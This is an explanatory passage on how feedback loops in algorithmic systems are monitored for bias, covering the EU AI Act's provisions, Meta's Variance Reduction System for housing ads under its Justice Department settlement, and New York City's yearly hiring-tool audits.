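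Monitoring all four indicators for five groups means 20 separate tests. Even with sequential methods, if each test had a 5% false alarm rate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. In the betting method, the auditor can bring the overall rate back to 5% by waiting until the gambler's wealth reaches 400 instead of 20. This takes only about twice as long, because wealth grows by multiplication. For the 5-point gap in selection rates, it takes about 2,140 pairs instead of 1,070.

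## What monitoring does the law require?

Few organisations have a legal duty to monitor indicators like these. The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing one because it mentions feedback loops by name, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, a lawsuit over housing ads led Meta to continuously measure skew in its ad delivery, and New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring software.

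### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and take appropriate measures against any feedback loops. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job ads and helping law enforcement authorities assess whether someone will reoffend.

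Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The original wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, makes a monitoring plan part of the system's technical documentation. Neither article specifies what to measure, how often, or how large a gap must be before the provider has to act.

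The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them six days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 72 has little practical force until those dates, because it requires providers to check compliance with the postponed rules.

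The same amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes monitoring easier, because tracking a gap between ethnic groups requires some data on ethnicity.

### Loops that the wording misses

Article 15(4) applies only to systems that "continue to learn", so it doesn't cover a fixed model whose output influences its later input, even though that is the risk the article describes. Suppose a European authority used a trained model that worked like Kentucky's old bail score and never updated it. A high score could lead to detention and then a conviction, which could raise the person's next score. A hand-written points formula might not count as AI under the Act at all.

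The law is less clear about occasional retraining. A provider that replaces its model every two years could argue that each version is a separate, fixed system, even though the feedback loop continues from one version to the next.

Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where outputs influence future inputs. This requirement applies whether or not the system keeps learning. But a provider that never builds a second version would examine its data only once, before the loop had started.

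Under the grace period that Cuatrecasas describes, the Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. But the 2024 text gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A private lender could therefore launch a fixed model in 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it left the design alone, while the model's decisions kept changing borrowers' records.

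Article 72 covers fixed models too, so a provider that monitored one carefully might find such a loop. But the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities from this monitoring. In predictive policing, that data could include patrol records. Ensign and colleagues' correction requires knowing how often officers visited each area, so a provider without those records could not apply it or check whether it was needed.

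### How Meta's system works

The US housing department filed a complaint about Facebook's housing ads in August 2018, and outside audits of ad delivery followed. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled within days. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which began running on US housing ads in January 2023.

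It compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to how many ads they saw. The measure of skew, which Meta calls variance, is:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the ad's views − group's share of the eligible audience|

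If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 60% of an ad's views, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Removing the skew would require moving one view in ten from women to men. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, estimates race from surnames and postal codes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta uses this measurement:

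1. **Measurement.** Once an ad has had enough views, the system calculates its variance by sex and by race.
2. **Prediction.** When the ad could appear to another user, one model for sex and one for race each predict whether showing it would reduce the skew. They receive a numerical summary of the user's behaviour, but not the user's sex or race.
3. **Adjustment.** If both models favour showing the ad, the system raises the advertiser's bid by a fixed multiple, chosen to bring an ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a stronger version, lowers it.
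4. **Updating.** The new views change the measured variance, which affects later bids.

This is a complete feedback loop, but it is deliberate and balancing, like a thermostat. Baumann points out that if the loop works, the result is the same as if Meta had used sex and race directly.

In a two-week A/B test at Meta, the stronger version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with the 92% and 68% that Meta's simulations had predicted. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the demands of running the system live and partly to the simulator not reproducing the auctions exactly. The effect usually took about two weeks to stabilise.

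### Targets and results

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay below a variance of 10% and what share had to stay below 5%. The department's letter to the court, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), lists these targets, which rose in stages. The latest results below come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid as the outside reviewer, with the department's consent.

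| Housing ads with more than 1,000 views | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Reported, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse reported that in late 2023, 81.3% of those ads were at or below 10% for race, just above the target of 80.1%.

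Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the match mainly confirms the arithmetic, because Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. The firm had no individual-level data for the period and tested Meta's method on synthetic data instead.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran identical ads in pairs, one labelled as a housing ad to switch the system on and one without the label. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They estimated the eligible audience from the average delivery of the ads that used the system, so this comparison is partly circular. But the raw figures also changed a lot. Black users received 60–65% of the views of a hair product ad without the system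 and 43–44% with it.

With the correction system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average across all 36 pairs, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. For the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less in four of six comparisons, so the system sometimes reduced a gap without giving either group more access.

The targets have weaknesses too. They measure views instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance if the eligible audience was half female. They also give small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, although Imana and colleagues do not claim that it did.

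### Job ads and the system's status in 2026

The settlement covered only housing ads, including ads for mortgages and home insurance. According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023 and planned to introduce it for housing and job ads in Canada that month.

The extension seems to have had much less effect. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of its views, and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one ad this way, with three repetitions, so other job ads might do better. Still, Meta had no agreed targets for these ads, and nobody outside the company was required to verify them.

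The settlement ran until 27 June 2026, but its public record is incomplete. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, dates from January 2025 and lists five of Guidehouse's reports. Five more reporting periods ended before the settlement did. It is unclear whether Meta was still running the system at the end of 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta still had special ad categories for housing, employment and financial products in August, but those categories could exist without the system.

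### Can the system detect a loop?

As a monitor, the system is fast. It measures skew while an ad is running, without waiting for an outcome window, and Imana and colleagues saw it take effect within hours. But it is poorly suited to finding a feedback loop, because it removes the skew that would reveal one. Suppose that Facebook's predictions for men and women drift further apart because of its own earlier ad delivery:

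| Invented example | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance without the system | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Reduction by the system | 8 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Variance in the compliance report | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Meta's system adjusts bids to reduce skew in who sees an ad, so the measured variance can stay steady while the underlying skew grows. Tracking how often the system has to adjust bids would help detect this, but Meta's reports to Guidehouse contained views and variances, not these adjustments. Meta could also estimate the uncorrected skew by rerunning past auctions without the adjustments, using the simulator it built to develop the system.

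The settlement required Meta to explain the likely cause of skew only if the reviewer could not verify that Meta had met the targets. Even a growing skew might not have triggered this requirement, since an ad's variance could rise from 1% to 4% without affecting any target. The system may also have weakened a feedback loop, because more balanced audiences give Facebook more balanced data to learn from, but the compliance figures cannot show this either.

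### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is simpler. Employers that use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Unlike the four-fifths rule, the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a low ratio can still comply if it meets these requirements.

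Detecting a loop takes more than one audit, and even a series of audits that could show a gap growing might do so too late. If a gap in selection rates grew by 3% a week, as in the earlier A/B test example, it would go from 5 percentage points to 23 in a year. An audit that pooled the year's applicants would report a gap of about 12 points, because it averages the early weeks with the recent ones. A gap that appeared and faded within two months would hardly affect the yearly figure.

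Selection rates also leave out people who stop applying. If women stop applying after repeated rejections, the tool may select those who remain at the same rate as men. The city's rules require employers to publish the number of applicants in each group, so someone could compare these numbers between years. But employers have to post only their most recent audit, so a longer series may exist only if somebody saves the old ones. Some audits use test data because the employer has too few real records, and test data cannot show how earlier decisions changed who applied later.

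The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

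### Who holds the data?

An advertising platform holds the predictions, bids, views and clicks it would need to detect a loop in its own ads, but not its users' race. Guidehouse notes that Meta's user database contains neither reported nor estimated race, so Meta has to estimate it for each analysis.

Outside researchers get only aggregated reports of who saw an ad, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). Meta's public library lets anyone search for active housing ads by advertiser or location, which helps with finding ads but not with detecting a feedback loop.

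Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. In principle, a researcher could ask for a platform's predictions and clicks over time. Article 40 does not cover courts, lenders or most employers.

The data needed to monitor recidivism scores may be split among several organisations. The developer knows the formula, the court knows the decision, and the police know about later arrests. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but the provider may depend on the court or employer for the records it needs. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a court kept logs for only six months, it would delete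 a defendant's score a year and a half before the end of a two-year follow-up period.
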